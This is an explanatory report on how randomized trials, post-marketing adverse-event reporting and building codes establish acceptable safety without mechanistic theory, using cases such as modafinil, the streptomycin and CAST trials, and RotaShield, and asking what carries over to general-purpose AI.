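# Clinical trials, adverse-event reporting and building codes as substitutes for missing theory, and what carries over to general-purpose AI

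## How can a product be made safe when nobody can explain how it works?

Medicine and construction have made drugs and buildings acceptably safe without a full account of how they work. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they act in the body, and engineers size concrete beams with formulas fitted to laboratory tests. These fields rely instead on randomized trials, reports of harm after a drug goes on sale, and building codes. Proposals to regulate general-purpose AI often borrow these methods, so it matters how well the methods work in medicine and construction and which parts of them would carry over to AI.

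Modafinil, sold in the US as Provigil, is a tablet that keeps people awake. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1998, and doctors now prescribe it to adults whose excessive sleepiness comes from narcolepsy, obstructive sleep apnoea or shift work disorder. The manufacturer, Cephalon, states in the drug's official label, *PROVIGIL (modafinil) tablets, for oral use, C-IV* (2022), that "the mechanism(s) through which modafinil promotes wakefulness is unknown". The sentence was the same in the December 1998 label, FDA's *Provigil (modafinil)* (1998), except that it read "the precise mechanism(s)".

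Pharmacologists have conflicting evidence about how modafinil works. It binds to the dopamine transporter, a protein that clears the signalling chemical dopamine from the gaps between nerve cells, and it does not keep mice awake if they lack that protein, which suggests that it acts through dopamine. But haloperidol, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, cancels the wakefulness that amphetamine produces in rats without reducing modafinil's effect. Prazosin, which blocks one of the receptors for adrenaline-like chemicals, does weaken modafinil's effect, but modafinil does nothing in other laboratory preparations that respond to adrenaline-like drugs.

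An overloaded concrete beam can fail in bending, when the steel bars inside it stretch and it sags, or in shear, when a diagonal crack opens and the beam breaks, often with little warning. Engineers have an accepted theory of bending failure, but Rafeeqi et al. (2015) report no consensus on any theory of shear failure, which is why codes of practice supply empirical equations instead. The American concrete standard, ACI 318, replaced its shear equations as recently as 2019 with a single relation that takes account of the member's depth (Kuchma, Wei et al., 2019, *Development of One-Way Shear Design Provisions of ACI 318-19 for Reinforced Concrete*).

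Both are cases of missing theory, meaning there is no accepted explanation of why a product works or fails, even where people can measure its effects.

### What US law asks when the mechanism is unknown

American drug law provides a standard place to acknowledge that nobody can explain how a drug works, in the FDA-approved labelling that comes with a prescription drug. FDA's *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug* (2006) defines this labelling as a compilation of information that the agency approves based on its own analysis of the manufacturer's application. The headings are fixed, and in the eCFR, the continuously updated online edition of US federal regulations, they include 12.1, "Mechanism of action", and 14, "Clinical Studies".

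21 CFR 201.57 specifies what goes under each heading. Under the version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), the manufacturer must summarise the drug's established mechanism in humans at various levels, from the receptor to the whole body. If the mechanism is not known, the manufacturer must include "a statement about the lack of information". This requirement predates modafinil's approval, since it was already in the Code of Federal Regulations (1997), and it remains in the eCFR's parallel rule for older drugs. The requirement would have little purpose if FDA refused every drug whose mechanism was unknown.

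The same regulation is far stricter about evidence that a drug is effective. An indication is the specific condition and patient group for which FDA has approved a drug, and any clinical study that a non-biological drug's label cites for an indication must be adequate and well controlled. Laboratory and animal findings generally need an FDA waiver to appear in the pharmacology section, unless controlled studies have shown that doctors need them to use the drug safely and effectively. Anti-infective drugs have a separate exception. A manufacturer that cannot explain how its drug works therefore only has to say so on the label, but it cannot claim an indication for a group of patients without trial evidence for that group. If the evidence for children is insufficient, for example, the label must state that.

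### Knowing that it works, why it works, and how it fails

These headings separate three kinds of knowledge that people often confuse when they talk about "understanding" a product. Knowing that a product works means knowing its effect, which is that people who used it under stated conditions did better than people who did not. Knowing why it works means knowing its mechanism, the chain of causes that leads from the product to the effect. Knowing how it fails means knowing its failure modes, the distinct ways it can go wrong, and having some idea of how often each occurs and what triggers it.

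The evidence for modafinil's effect is strong. In two nine-week trials, researchers randomly assigned 558 people with narcolepsy to 200 mg a day, 400 mg a day or a placebo, and measured how many minutes they could stay awake when asked to try. In one trial, patients on 200 mg started at 5.8 minutes and gained 2.3, while those on placebo lost 0.7, a difference of three minutes. In the other trial the difference was 2.9 minutes. The gain is modest, but it appeared in both trials, and researchers could measure it without knowing how the drug works in the brain.

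Some of the harms of the drug modafinil appeared in trials, and others only after it went on sale. In trials in children, 13 of 1,585 patients on modafinil, about 0.8%, stopped taking it because of a rash, compared with none of 380 on placebo. One of the 13 had a possible case of Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a skin reaction that can kill. After the drug went on sale, doctors around the world reported rare cases of Stevens-Johnson syndrome and related reactions in adults and children. The rate of these reports exceeds the background rate of one to two cases per million people per year, even though many cases go unreported. Reports after marketing also included angioedema, a dangerous swelling of the face and throat that no patient in the modafinil trials had.

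No known factor predicts which patients will get a serious rash, or which mild-looking rashes will become serious. Cephalon therefore advises patients to stop the drug at the first sign of any rash, unless the rash clearly has another cause. Some patients will give up a useful drug over a harmless rash, and Cephalon warns that stopping may not prevent the worst outcome. If doctors knew how the drug causes these rashes, they might be able to screen patients beforehand.

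Engineers know how a beam fails in shear and can measure the load at which it does, but they have no agreed explanation of why it fails at that load. A good theory of one failure mode also doesn't protect against another. A beam that is strong enough to carry a given load according to bending theory may still break in shear under a smaller one.

Theory is rarely missing entirely. Nobody can explain how modafinil keeps people awake, but pharmacologists know that the liver breaks most of it down. When researchers gave the drug to nine patients with cirrhosis, its clearance from the body fell by about 60% and its concentration in the blood doubled. The recommended dose for people with severe liver disease is therefore half the usual one. People disagree about whether regulators could manage without this kind of partial theory.

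### Intellectual debt

In his 2019 essay *Intellectual Debt*, Jonathan Zittrain uses that term for the practice of putting an answer to use before anyone can explain why it works. He adapts it from "technical debt", which in software engineering means the extra work that a quick patch creates later. Drug discovery has long run this way. Researchers try a substance on mice, move on to human trials if the mice improve, and may or may not go back to find the mechanism.

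Zittrain cites aspirin as a drug that science explained long after it was introduced. He dates the drug to 1897 and the explanation to 1995. The second date is open to argument, because it depends on how much detail an explanation needs. By 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane had shown that aspirin blocks the production of prostaglandins, chemicals involved in pain and inflammation, and many textbooks would count that as the explanation.

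He thinks only a pedant would turn down a life-saving drug because its mechanism was unknown, but he worries about many such debts existing side by side. As unexplained drugs multiply, he argues, the number of tests needed to find harmful interactions must grow exponentially. The number of possible combinations does grow that fast. Among 100 drugs there are 4,950 pairs, 161,700 trios, and about 10 to the power of 30 combinations of all sizes. No one can test them all, so many interactions are found when patients take the drugs together.

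Zittrain's clearest example is a pair of Amazon booksellers who in 2011 were each pricing the same used biology book by a simple formula. One set its price at 99.83% of its rival's, and the other at 127.059% of the first seller's. Together the formulas multiplied the price by about 1.27 every round, enough to take a $50 book past $1.7 million in 44 rounds. The cheaper copy had reached roughly that price when a biologist noticed. Each formula made commercial sense alone, so inspecting either one separately would not have caught the problem.

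For drugs, the danger is smaller than the number of possible combinations suggests, because partial theory lets researchers rule many of them out. Modafinil weakly stimulates CYP3A4, a liver enzyme that breaks down many other medicines. A doctor who knows this can expect lower blood levels of hormonal contraceptives, the transplant drug cyclosporine and the sedative triazolam. In one study, total exposure to triazolam fell by 59% after modafinil treatment. Researchers can check a new drug against a handful of enzymes and skip testing most drug pairs. Zittrain's argument is stronger where products affect one another in ways nobody has mapped, as the two pricing formulas did.

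Zittrain expects machine learning to be such a place. Its systems find patterns that predict well but offer no theory of why, and their outputs become inputs to other systems. Their failures can also be strange. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat in ways no human would notice, and Google's image classifier labelled it guacamole with complete confidence. Zittrain proposes keeping a record, like a balance sheet, of where unexplained answers are in use, so that researchers can work first on the ones where a mistake would do the most harm.

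### Trials, reports and codes

Medicine and construction use clinical trials, adverse-event reporting and building codes to manage gaps in their theory. This report calls each of these a regime, meaning a method of gathering evidence or setting rules, together with the bodies that require and enforce it.

Before a product is released, researchers test it in randomized trials. They assign people by chance to the treatment or a comparison, then compare the two groups to learn whether the product works and what its more common harms are.

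After a drug goes on sale, doctors, patients and manufacturers can report adverse events, which are any harmful occurrences after use of a product, whether or not the product caused them. Analysts search these reports for harms too rare or too slow to have appeared in the trials. Provigil's label gives telephone numbers at Teva Pharmaceuticals and FDA for reporting suspected reactions, and it includes the angioedema cases because someone reported them.

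Building codes, which are legally adopted minimum rules for the design, materials and construction of buildings, operate at the design stage. Engineers break beams in laboratories, fit formulas to the results, and add a safety margin, which is the gap between the load a structure is expected to carry and the load it can bear. A designer who has never seen those tests can then apply the formulas.

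The timing differs because the products differ. One modafinil tablet is much like the next, so results from a few thousand patients are evidence about the millions who take the drug later. Most buildings are one of a kind, and nobody can build five hundred copies of a hospital to measure how often they collapse. Engineers therefore test parts and write rules for combining them. None of the three regimes requires an explanation of how the product works, although each can use one.

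### What "acceptably safe" means

In both fields, a product is acceptably safe when a responsible body has decided to tolerate its remaining risk in return for its benefit. That judgement depends on what the benefit is and who decides.

Whether a drug is considered safe depends heavily on its benefit, as modafinil shows. The FDA allows its sale despite a known risk of life-threatening rash because it helps adults with narcolepsy stay awake. The agency has not approved it for any use in children. Dose also matters. Patients have tolerated 400 mg a day well, but there is no consistent evidence that it helps more than 200 mg, the recommended dose. A claim that modafinil is safe therefore has to specify the patient, the condition and the dose.

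FDA decides whether a drug is acceptable in general, and a doctor and patient then decide whether to use it in a particular case. Buildings involve more steps. According to STRUCTURE magazine's *Building Code Requirements for Structural Concrete*, ACI 318 contains the requirements for structural concrete needed to protect public health and safety, and is meant for the engineer or building official responsible for the contract documents. S. K. Ghosh Associates' *An Overview of Changes from ACI 318-14 to ACI 318-19* notes that the 2021 International Building Code, a model code, refers to the 2019 edition, and that major American jurisdictions have been adopting that code. Engineers choose the formula, and a public authority makes it binding on builders by adopting a code that refers to it. A patient can decline a tablet, but office workers have less say over their risk because they have no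 practical way to check the floor.

General-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and be built into many products, raise the same question. Developers can measure how a model performs on a test, but no accepted theory explains why it gives a particular answer or predicts where it will fail. These models also have no equivalent of a drug's indication, the condition it is approved to treat, so regulators have no single benefit to weigh against the risk.

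## How does a randomized trial test a drug whose mechanism is unknown?

Researchers could measure modafinil's effect without knowing how the drug acts because they let chance decide who took it. If they had instead compared patients whose doctors happened to prescribe it with patients whose doctors did not, some doctors would have kept the drug for their sleepiest patients and others for the patients most likely to take it as directed. Either habit would have distorted the comparison by introducing a confounder, a difference between the groups, other than the treatment, that affects the outcome. Researchers can adjust for confounders they have measured but not for ones nobody has thought of, and when a disease or drug is poorly understood, nobody can list them all.

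### How chance makes up for unknown causes

In a trial of 100 patients with a lung infection, 30 might carry an undiscovered gene that makes the infection deadlier. A researcher shuffles 100 cards, half marked "drug" and half marked "no drug", and deals one to each patient. The shuffle has no connection with the gene, so on average 15 carriers land in each group. It also balances, on average, age, diet, the severity of the infection and every other influence on survival, including those no one has measured.

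The researcher then gives the drug to one group and treats both groups alike in every other way. The patients who don't get the drug are the control group, and their results estimate what would have happened to the treated patients without it. If the drug does nothing, any gap between the groups comes from chance in how patients were assigned, and the researcher can calculate how large a gap chance tends to produce. A much larger gap is evidence that the drug caused it. The researcher doesn't need to know about the gene or how the drug works.

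Ronald Fisher, the statistician who developed this theory for crop experiments in the 1920s, wrote that it freed the experimenter from worrying about "the innumerable causes by which his data may be disturbed". But these causes even out only on average. In the example, more than a quarter of random assignments would put at least 18 carriers in one group and at most 12 in the other. The philosopher John Worrall objected in 2002 that there are indefinitely many possible confounders, so for all anyone knows the groups will probably differ on at least one.

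Senn (2026), in *Randomisation in Clinical Trials*, argues that only the combined effect of hidden causes matters, and that this effect is finite however many causes there are. Hidden causes also make patients within the same group differ from one another, so researchers can estimate the combined effect from the scatter inside each group and make the margin of error wide enough to allow for it. Senn's example is an asthma trial that compared several inhaled treatments. For two of the treatments, 71 patients took both on different occasions, so each patient's genes and medical history cancelled out of the comparison. Another 74 patients took only one of the two, 37 on each. The estimate from these 74 differed considerably from the estimate from the 71, but it also had a much wider margin of error. Senn concludes that it was less precise but no less valid.

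He thinks researchers who randomize should still use what they can see. The chance of rolling a total of ten with two dice is one in twelve, but once the first die has landed on two, the chance is zero. In the same way, if one group turns out to be visibly older, the analysis should take age into account, while randomization deals with the causes that nobody has observed.

Austin Bradford Hill, the statistician who did most to bring random assignment into medicine, had a more practical reason for it. Researchers had long used alternation, giving the treatment to every second patient, but a doctor who knows what the next patient will get can choose whom to enrol. *The problematic history of randomised controlled trials Part 1* (Matthews, 2025) describes a British trial of a pneumonia serum that Hill reviewed in 1933. There was evidence that doctors had put older patients into the control group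 to avoid wasting serum on them. Doctors who can read a random list in advance can do the same, so Hill also insisted on hiding the list.

### The streptomycin trial

Hill applied both precautions in the trial behind the Medical Research Council's *Streptomycin treatment of pulmonary tuberculosis* (1948), which many historians treat as the start of the modern clinical trial. Streptomycin, a new antibiotic, killed tuberculosis bacteria in the test tube and protected infected guinea pigs, but biologists took more than another decade to work out that it disrupts how bacteria make proteins.

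Crofton (2004), one of the trial's doctors, recalls in *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy* that post-war Britain had few dollars and could buy only a little of the drug. The researchers needed no control group for tuberculosis of the brain lining, because it killed almost everyone who caught it and any recovery was evidence that the drug worked. But patients often recovered from tuberculosis of the lungs on their own, even when it was advanced. Hill argued that with so little streptomycin available, it would be unethical not to compare it with bed rest, the standard treatment.

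The researchers admitted 107 patients aged 15 to 30 with severe, recent disease in both lungs. For each hospital and sex, they prepared a numbered series of sealed envelopes containing cards marked S for streptomycin or C for control, in an order taken from random numbers. The staff opened the next envelope only after accepting a patient. Fifty-five patients were assigned to streptomycin and bed rest, and 52 to bed rest alone.

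Blinding keeps people from knowing who received which treatment, so that their expectations cannot affect the results. Guy Scadding, who sat on the trial's committee, remembered that full blinding was impossible, according to *J Guy Scadding and the move from alternation to randomization*. But neither the specialists who graded the chest X-rays nor the bacteriologists knew which patients had received the drug. The patients did not know they were in a trial, which an ethics committee would probably not allow today.

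After six months, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin had died (7%), compared with 14 of the 52 controls (27%). Crofton reports 15 control deaths, but the original statistics are consistent with 14.

Because the envelopes assigned patients at random, we can calculate how likely luck alone was to produce such a gap. Of the 107 patients, 18 died. If streptomycin did nothing, the same 18 would have died whichever card they drew, and on average about nine of them would have drawn an S. The probability that exactly k of them drew an S is C(18, k) × C(89, 55 − k) ÷ C(107, 55), where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. This gives 0.52% for four, 0.10% for three and about 0.01% for two or fewer, so the chance of four or fewer is about 0.64%, or one in 157. Including results at least as unlikely in the other direction raises it to about 0.9%.

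That last figure is a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the treatment had no effect. By convention, researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%. A p-value is not the probability that the drug is useless, which also depends on how plausible the drug was before the trial. Armitage (2009), in *A statistical note on the analysis of the 1948 MRC streptomycin trial*, thinks Hill almost certainly used the chi-square test, an approximate method that puts the p-value between 0.1% and 1%, consistent with the direct count.

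The benefit did not last. Crofton reports that over the next six months, eight more patients died in the streptomycin group and nine in the control group. At the six-month point, bacteriologists could still grow tuberculosis bacteria from the sputum of 47 of the 55 treated patients. The bacteria had become resistant to the drug, especially after the fourth month. Doctors had never seen resistance develop within individual patients taking penicillin. Researchers soon found that combining streptomycin with para-aminosalicylic acid worked far better than either drug alone and reduced resistance. Comparing deaths was enough to establish that streptomycin helped, but laboratory work on the bacteria explained why it stopped helping and pointed to a remedy.

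### What American law requires before approval

The 1938 drug law required manufacturers in the United States to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but until 1962 they had no legal duty to prove that it worked. Congress changed this after the thalidomide disaster, and the FDA must now refuse a drug unless its maker provides "substantial evidence" of effectiveness. The law defines this as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug "will have the effect it purports or is represented to have".

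Under FDA's regulations, researchers running an adequate and well-controlled study must state their objective, compare the drug validly with a control, assign patients by a method that minimises bias, take further steps against bias such as blinding, and measure the outcome reliably. They do not have to explain the result. The regulations also allow a comparison with past patients when a disease has high and predictable mortality, as the British committee reasoned about tuberculosis of the brain lining. FDA long read the law as normally requiring two trials, but in 1997 Congress confirmed that the agency may accept one supported by other evidence.

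Manufacturers usually gather this evidence in three phases. In Phase I, researchers give the drug to roughly 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers, to learn how the body handles it and which side effects appear as the dose rises. In Phase II, they give it to at most a few hundred patients with the disease, to look for early signs of benefit, common short-term harms and a suitable dose. Phase III trials enrol several hundred to several thousand patients and normally supply the main evidence for approval.

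Before a Phase III trial starts, researchers name its primary endpoint, the outcome on which they will judge the drug. They do this in advance because the more outcomes they test, the more likely it is that at least one will look like a success by chance. If they test a useless drug on 20 outcomes and count any p-value below 5% as a success, they should expect one false success on average.

Teslo reports in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that only about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials succeeds, although each looked good enough in the laboratory for someone to pay for the trials. Among those that reach Phase III, about 58% succeed. For osteoporosis drugs the figure is almost 84%, because female rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause and respond similarly to drugs. Better biological knowledge therefore helps researchers choose which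 drugs to test, but about one in six osteoporosis drugs still fails in Phase III.

### A plausible theory that killed patients

In the 1980s cardiologists had a persuasive theory about how to prevent sudden death after a heart attack. A damaged heart often produces extra beats, in which its main pumping chamber contracts too early. These beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes, and patients with more extra beats were more likely to die. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the beats, so it seemed that they would save lives.

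The FDA had approved both drugs for life-threatening rhythm disorders, and for milder ones that caused symptoms if the doctor judged the benefit worth the risk. Maloney's *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989) describes vigorous marketing that played down the danger that the drugs themselves could disturb the heart's rhythm. Doctors also used them widely against harmless extra beats. According to the manufacturers, more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other by April 1989.

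The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a government research agency, had by then put the theory to a test. After a pilot study with about 500 patients, it launched the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) in June 1987, planning to enrol 4,400 people at 27 centres. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, the researchers first gave patients the drugs openly and randomized only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. After randomization, neither patients nor doctors knew who received a drug and who received a placebo.

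In April 1989, a safety board independent of the researchers and manufacturers found that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo, and the institute stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives the final count for 1,498 patients followed for ten months on average. Of the 755 on the drugs, 63 (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The difference is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

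Most of the extra deaths were the kind the drugs were supposed to prevent. Disturbed heart rhythm killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems, mostly new heart attacks and heart failure, killed 17 and 5. The remaining deaths, three on the drugs and five on placebo, were unrelated to the heart. The researchers said they did not know why the drugs killed people, but they had shown that doctors should stop giving the drugs to patients like these.

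Doctors could hardly have discovered this from their own patients. A doctor with 20 such patients on the drugs could expect about 1.7 deaths in ten months, compared with 0.7 without the drugs. One extra death among people who had recently had heart attacks would not have looked suspicious. Non-fatal problems, including fainting and new heart attacks, were equally common in both groups, so they gave no warning either. Patients' heart tracings also improved, so a doctor who trusted the theory would have thought the treatment was working.

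The researchers carried on testing a third drug, moricizine, in a second stage of the trial. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it. They stopped that stage early too.

### What the trial says about trusting a mechanism

The philosopher Jeremy Howick concludes that statistical evidence from randomized trials is often a better guide than reasoning from a mechanism that people only partly understand. Another philosopher, Bennett Holman, objects that Howick's account leaves out how the theory came to be accepted. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* (Leefmann, 2021) describes both views.

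According to Holman, cardiologists never agreed on the theory. Bernard Lown, who had helped promote the idea that extra beats lead to sudden death, warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment for them. FDA and the drug companies then held a conference to decide what manufacturers would have to prove. Most speakers favoured accepting evidence that a drug suppressed extra beats instead of requiring evidence that it lengthened survival, and the chairman, who had industry support, cut off critical discussion. FDA accepted the conclusion, although several of its staff acknowledged that suppressing extra beats did not guarantee a benefit to patients. Leefmann relies on this history without checking it independently.

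If Holman is right, the case is weaker evidence against reasoning from mechanisms in general, because many of the people who understood this mechanism best had doubts about it. But only a trial that counted deaths settled the question, and it would have been needed even if the conference had been completely fair.

The theory failed at steps that nobody had tested. The extra beats might have been a sign of a damaged heart rather than the cause of death, in which case suppressing them would do no good. Even if the beats were dangerous, the drugs might have had some other effect that was worse. Showing that a drug suppresses the beats confirms only one step of the theory. Maloney points out that beta blockers, another group of heart drugs, did improve survival after heart attacks, apparently for reasons unrelated to extra beats. A doctor who chose drugs by how well they suppressed the beats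 would have picked the wrong ones.

### What a good trial can still get wrong

A sound randomized trial can still mislead people who use its results. Besides sometimes being too small to reveal rare harms, it can do so for four main reasons.

Researchers must choose which outcome a trial will measure. A clinical endpoint measures how patients feel, function or survive. A surrogate endpoint is a marker, such as fewer extra heartbeats, that researchers expect to predict a clinical endpoint. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a trial in which 48 people with suspected heart attacks received lorcainide, a drug similar to flecainide, and 47 received a placebo. After six weeks, nine patients on lorcainide had died and one on placebo. But the trial's primary endpoint was severe rhythm disturbance, which was less common on lorcainide among the patients whose hearts the researchers could still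 record. The researchers reported that the drug was effective against arrhythmia and noted that they had not designed the study to measure survival.

Surrogates remain common because clinical endpoints are slow and expensive. Researchers running osteoporosis trials have to wait for participants to break bones, so the trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion, according to Teslo. Only two osteoporosis drugs are in late-stage development. For blood cancers, by contrast, the FDA relies on short-term surrogates in about 92% of approvals, and companies invest more in treatments for these cancers. Using a surrogate brings some theory back into the trial, because researchers must already have good reason to think that changing the marker will change patients' outcomes.

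Trials also end sooner than treatment. If the streptomycin researchers had stopped after three months, before most of the resistance appeared, they would have overestimated the drug. Modafinil's two narcolepsy trials lasted nine weeks, but narcolepsy is lifelong.

The patients in a trial may also differ from those who later take the drug. The streptomycin trial had nobody over 30. According to *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias*, CAST enrolled only people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and whose hearts pumped less well than normal and produced at least six extra beats an hour. Researchers do not choose trial patients at random from everyone with the disease, so the calculation that supports the comparison inside the trial does not guarantee that the result holds outside it. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has argued that applying a result to a new setting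 requires further knowledge about that setting.

Doctors have made this mistake with CAST. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* criticises treatment guidelines for extending the warning against flecainide, without relevant data, to people with very different heart conditions. Some evidence suggests that the drug is safer in other patients. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* reports that 236 Americans who took it for rhythm disorders arising in the upper part of the heart survived about as well over six years as 154 patients at a specialist clinic. But nobody assigned those patients at random, so the comparison is open to the confounding that CAST avoided. The guidelines may be too strict, but this evidence cannot establish that they are.

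Finally, a trial measures an average. In Senn's view, it is hard enough to establish whether a treatment had any effect in a trial and how large the average effect was. Finding out whether everyone benefited equally is harder still. Streptomycin cut deaths at six months from about 27 in 100 to 7 in 100. It could have saved 20 patients in every 100 and harmed none, or saved 25 and killed 5 who would otherwise have lived. The death counts would be the same in both cases, and nobody can tell which happened, because each patient was assigned to only one group and their outcome in the other is unknown. In a long-term condition such as asthma, researchers can give the same person both treatments in turn, ideally more than once, and compare the results, but they cannot do that when the outcome is death.

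## How rare can a harm be before a trial misses it?

The CAST researchers found that two heart drugs were dangerous because the drugs killed about one extra patient in every 21. If the drugs had killed one extra patient in every 2,100, there would most likely have been no extra deaths among the 755 patients taking them, and the trial would have given no warning. Researchers can find a harm only if it is common enough to appear among the people they study, and they can calculate roughly how common it must be.

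### The rule of three

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in a proportion p of the people who take it, and researchers give it to n people. Each person has a probability of 1 − p of avoiding liver failure. If one person's outcome does not affect another's, the probability that none of the n people develops it is (1 − p)^n.

The researchers want to know how high p could be, given that they saw no cases. By convention they rule out any value so high that they would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing none. The highest value they cannot rule out is the solution of

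(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if researchers see no event in n independent cases, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. For example, a surgeon who has done a new operation 50 times without a death can rule out only death rates above about 6% (the exact bound is 5.8%, or about one in 17). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read that an operation has a complication rate of zero.

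The rule assumes that the researchers would have noticed every case. If they would have missed half of them, 1,500 patients provide only as much evidence as 750, and the bound doubles. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore advises readers who see the claim "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, in how many patients and for how long.

### What a normal drug programme can rule out

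In the 1990s regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on how many people a manufacturer should normally treat with a drug before approval. Their guideline, ICH E1, covers drugs taken for more than six months for non-life-threatening conditions. The numbers in the first two columns below come from the European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995), and the third column is calculated with the rule of three.

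| People treated | Length of treatment | Highest rate compatible with no cases |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,500 | Any, including short-term | 1 in 500 |
| 300 to 600 | Six months | 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 |
| 100 | One year | About 1 in 33 |

The regulators chose six months for the middle group because most harms from a drug first appear, and are most frequent, in the first few months. They admitted that they chose the figure of 100 people for a year largely by judgement. They did not expect trials to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients.

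A harm that affects 1 in 10,000 people will usually not appear in a trial programme of 1,500. The chance of seeing at least one case is 1 − 0.9999^1500, or about 14%. Researchers would need to treat about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If a million people later take the drug, about 100 of them will suffer this harm.

Many manufacturers test their drugs on about as many people as the guideline suggests. Among 200 new medicines that European regulators approved between 2000 and 2010, the median number of patients studied was 1,708 for standard medicines and 438 for rare-disease medicines. If a harm doesn't appear in any of 438 people, that rules out only rates above about 1 in 146.

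Under ICH E1, manufacturers may need larger or longer studies in some circumstances, several of which depend on partial theory. They may need them if animal tests, or experience with chemically related drugs, suggest a harm that develops late. They may also need them if the benefit is small or only a few of those treated will benefit, as when doctors give a preventive drug to healthy people.

The upper bound can also make a drug look more dangerous than it probably is. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), who work for drug companies, give an example in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* of a drug that 6,000 patients take for six months without a case of liver failure. The rule of three puts the upper bound at one case per 1,000 patients per year. If liver failure normally affects one person in 100,000 a year, the trials have ruled out only rates more than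 100 times higher than normal. That does not mean the drug probably causes liver failure at that rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who use the upper bound to be cautious may make worse decisions. A regulator who treated it as the actual rate might refuse a useful drug over a risk that is almost certainly much smaller. The paper recommends starting from what is already known, such as the record of similar drugs, and working with the whole range of plausible rates.

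### When the harm also happens without the drug

The rule of three applies when researchers see no cases. Many harms that a drug can cause, such as heart attacks, also happen to people who don't take the drug, so researchers have to compare the number of cases in two groups.

Suppose one person in 1,000 would have a heart attack during a trial anyway, and the drug raises this to two in 1,000. With 1,500 people in each group, researchers should expect three heart attacks on the drug and one or two on placebo. Chance could easily produce that difference even if the drug were harmless, and it could also hide a real increase in risk.

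Researchers planning a larger trial have to decide how often they are willing to be wrong in each direction. The usual 5% threshold for significance limits false alarms. They also choose the trial's power, which is the probability that it will detect a harm of a given size if the drug really causes it. The usual choice is 80%. If the two rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

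n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 is how many standard deviations apart the two results must be to count as significant. If the expected gap were exactly that wide, chance would make the observed gap smaller in half of all trials, and those trials would miss the difference. Adding 0.84 makes the expected gap wide enough for 80% of trials to reach significance.

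For rates of 2 and 1 in 1,000, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.002995 ÷ 0.000001, or about 23,500 people per group. Researchers would expect 47 heart attacks on the drug and 23 or 24 on placebo. The trial would need about 47,000 people in total, about 30 times as many as ICH E1 suggests, and would still miss the doubling one time in five. If the drug raised the rate from 1 to only 1.5 in 1,000, researchers would need about 78,000 people per group.

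Most trials are just large enough to show that a drug works. Hammad and colleagues point out that readers should not dismiss a suspected harm merely because such a trial found no significant difference.

### RotaShield

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. In the late 1990s it hospitalised about 50,000 American children a year and killed 20 to 40, and worldwide it killed an estimated 600,000 children under five annually. In August 1998 the FDA licensed the first rotavirus vaccine, Wyeth's RotaShield, and government advisers recommended it for all healthy infants.

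During the trials, a few infants had developed intussusception, in which one segment of the bowel slides inside the next and blocks it. The condition sometimes requires surgery and can be fatal if untreated. It also occurs without vaccination, in roughly 50 of every 100,000 infants a year. *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, a 1999 report by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, lists five cases among 10,054 vaccinated infants in the trials and one among 4,633 controls.

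The rate was more than twice as high in the vaccinated group, but the researchers had only six cases. About 68% of the infants had received the vaccine, so if it had no effect, each case had a 68% chance of being in that group. The probability that at least five of the six would be there is about 39%. Three of the five vaccinated infants had fallen ill six or seven days after a dose, which suggested a link, but the overall difference was far from statistically significant. Wyeth listed intussusception on the label as a possible reaction, and the government's advisers asked for monitoring after release.

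By 7 July 1999, doctors and others had reported 15 cases among vaccinated infants to the national system for vaccine reports, and 12 of those infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses by June, and CDC calculated that 14 to 16 infants would have developed the condition within a week of a dose by chance alone. The 12 reported cases were below that range, but people report only some of the cases that occur, so the actual number could have been above it.

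CDC therefore looked at other evidence. At Kaiser Permanente in northern California, the rate in the week after vaccination was 314 cases per 100,000 infants per year, compared with 45 among infants who had never had the vaccine. In Minnesota, the rate in the week after vaccination was 292. Both post-vaccination rates were based on a handful of cases, and the Kaiser difference was not significant after adjustment for age. On 16 July CDC advised doctors to postpone vaccination until November. The rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, so children lost little protection by waiting.

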